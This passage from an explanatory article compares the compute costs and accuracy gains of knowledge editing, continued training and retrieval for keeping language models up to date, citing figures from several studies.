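The paper also gives an example of editing failing. WISE was edited with every change in who was the world's richest person, then asked who held the title on five different dates. It answered "Elon Musk" every time, which was correct for two of the dates. The paper attributes this to later edits overwriting earlier ones. That may be right, but WISE's scores are almost identical to those of the unedited model, so the edits may have had little or no effect.

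Retrieval was easier in this test than on the web because every record was a single dated statement, with no old interviews or reprinted news to sort through.

### What each update costs

No study compares the costs of all the options, but published figures allow a rough comparison for one month of news, about 100,000 articles in StreamingQA.

Retraining the StreamingQA generator took 200,000 steps, while each monthly fine-tuning took 10,000. A year of monthly updates would therefore take 120,000 steps, still fewer than one retraining.

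In the 2023 work on learning from news streams, training GPT-2 XL (about 1.5 billion weights) took 0.77 seconds per article on one A100 GPU. At that rate, 100,000 articles would take about 21 hours.

Adding the same articles to an index means running each one through the passage encoder once. The encoder in the original RAG system has 110 million weights, about a fourteenth as many as GPT-2 XL, and running text through a model takes roughly a third of the compute of training on it. On those assumptions, indexing the month's articles would take about half an hour. A larger generator increases the compute needed for training but not for indexing.

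| Option | Rough cost | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 200,000 steps | every update |
| Continued training | 10,000 steps; about 21 GPU-hours for GPT-2 XL | every month |
| Adding articles to the index | about half a GPU-hour | every month |
| Searching | up to double the answering time | every question |

The last row comes from Thede and colleagues, whose RAG system took at most twice as long to answer once its index held all 500,000 or so facts. If an answer takes one second of GPU time without retrieval and two with it, the extra seconds would add up to the month's training after about 77,000 questions, which a popular assistant would reach quickly. Retrieval therefore takes less compute than training to update, but more to answer each question.

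Search loops take more computation. In the long-search tests by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, a typical question could add 36,000 to 84,000 tokens of search results to the input, depending on the model.

Continued training also creates extra work. Öncel and colleagues recommend doing it before the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. A developer who follows this advice has to repeat those stages, and presumably the safety tests, after each update.

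### When it pays to do both

If the retriever finds the right page, updating the generator's weights adds very little. When Liška and colleagues gave Fusion-in-Decoder the correct article for each recent question, monthly fine-tuning raised its score only from 0.727 to 0.733. When the model used the retriever's results instead, the gain was 0.016, about three times as large. Both gains are small, but they fit the team's view that newer weights make up for retrieval errors.

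The same thing happened when OpenAI updated GPT-4. In *Evaluating RAG System Performance*, Dige, Willes and Emerson compared versions with cutoffs in April and December 2023 on 2,556 questions about news from the last four months of that year. The score, from 0 to 1, combines factual agreement with similarity in meaning.

| Cutoff | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 0.292 | 0.500 |
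| December 2023 | 0.377 | 0.514 |

The newer cutoff was worth 0.085 without retrieval and 0.014 with it. Retrieval helped even the model that had probably trained on the articles.

Fine-tuning can also improve a RAG system without adding the facts it needs. Dige and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on questions about 500 decisions of the Ontario Superior Court and tested it on decisions from the following month. RAG alone scored 0.524, and RAG with the fine-tuned model scored 0.580. The test decisions weren't in the training set, so the model must have improved at something more general, perhaps reading judgments or answering in the expected form.

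Updating the weights might also help a search-augmented model write better queries. A model that has learned about Lores can search for "Enrique Lores PayPal", while an older one may search for "Alex Chriss" and find pages about him. This seems likely to me, but the systems in these comparisons mostly searched with the user's question, and none of the studies measured whether newer weights lead to better queries. A study could test this by taking two versions of the same model with different training cutoffs, asking them about the same changed facts with the same search tool, and comparing their queries.
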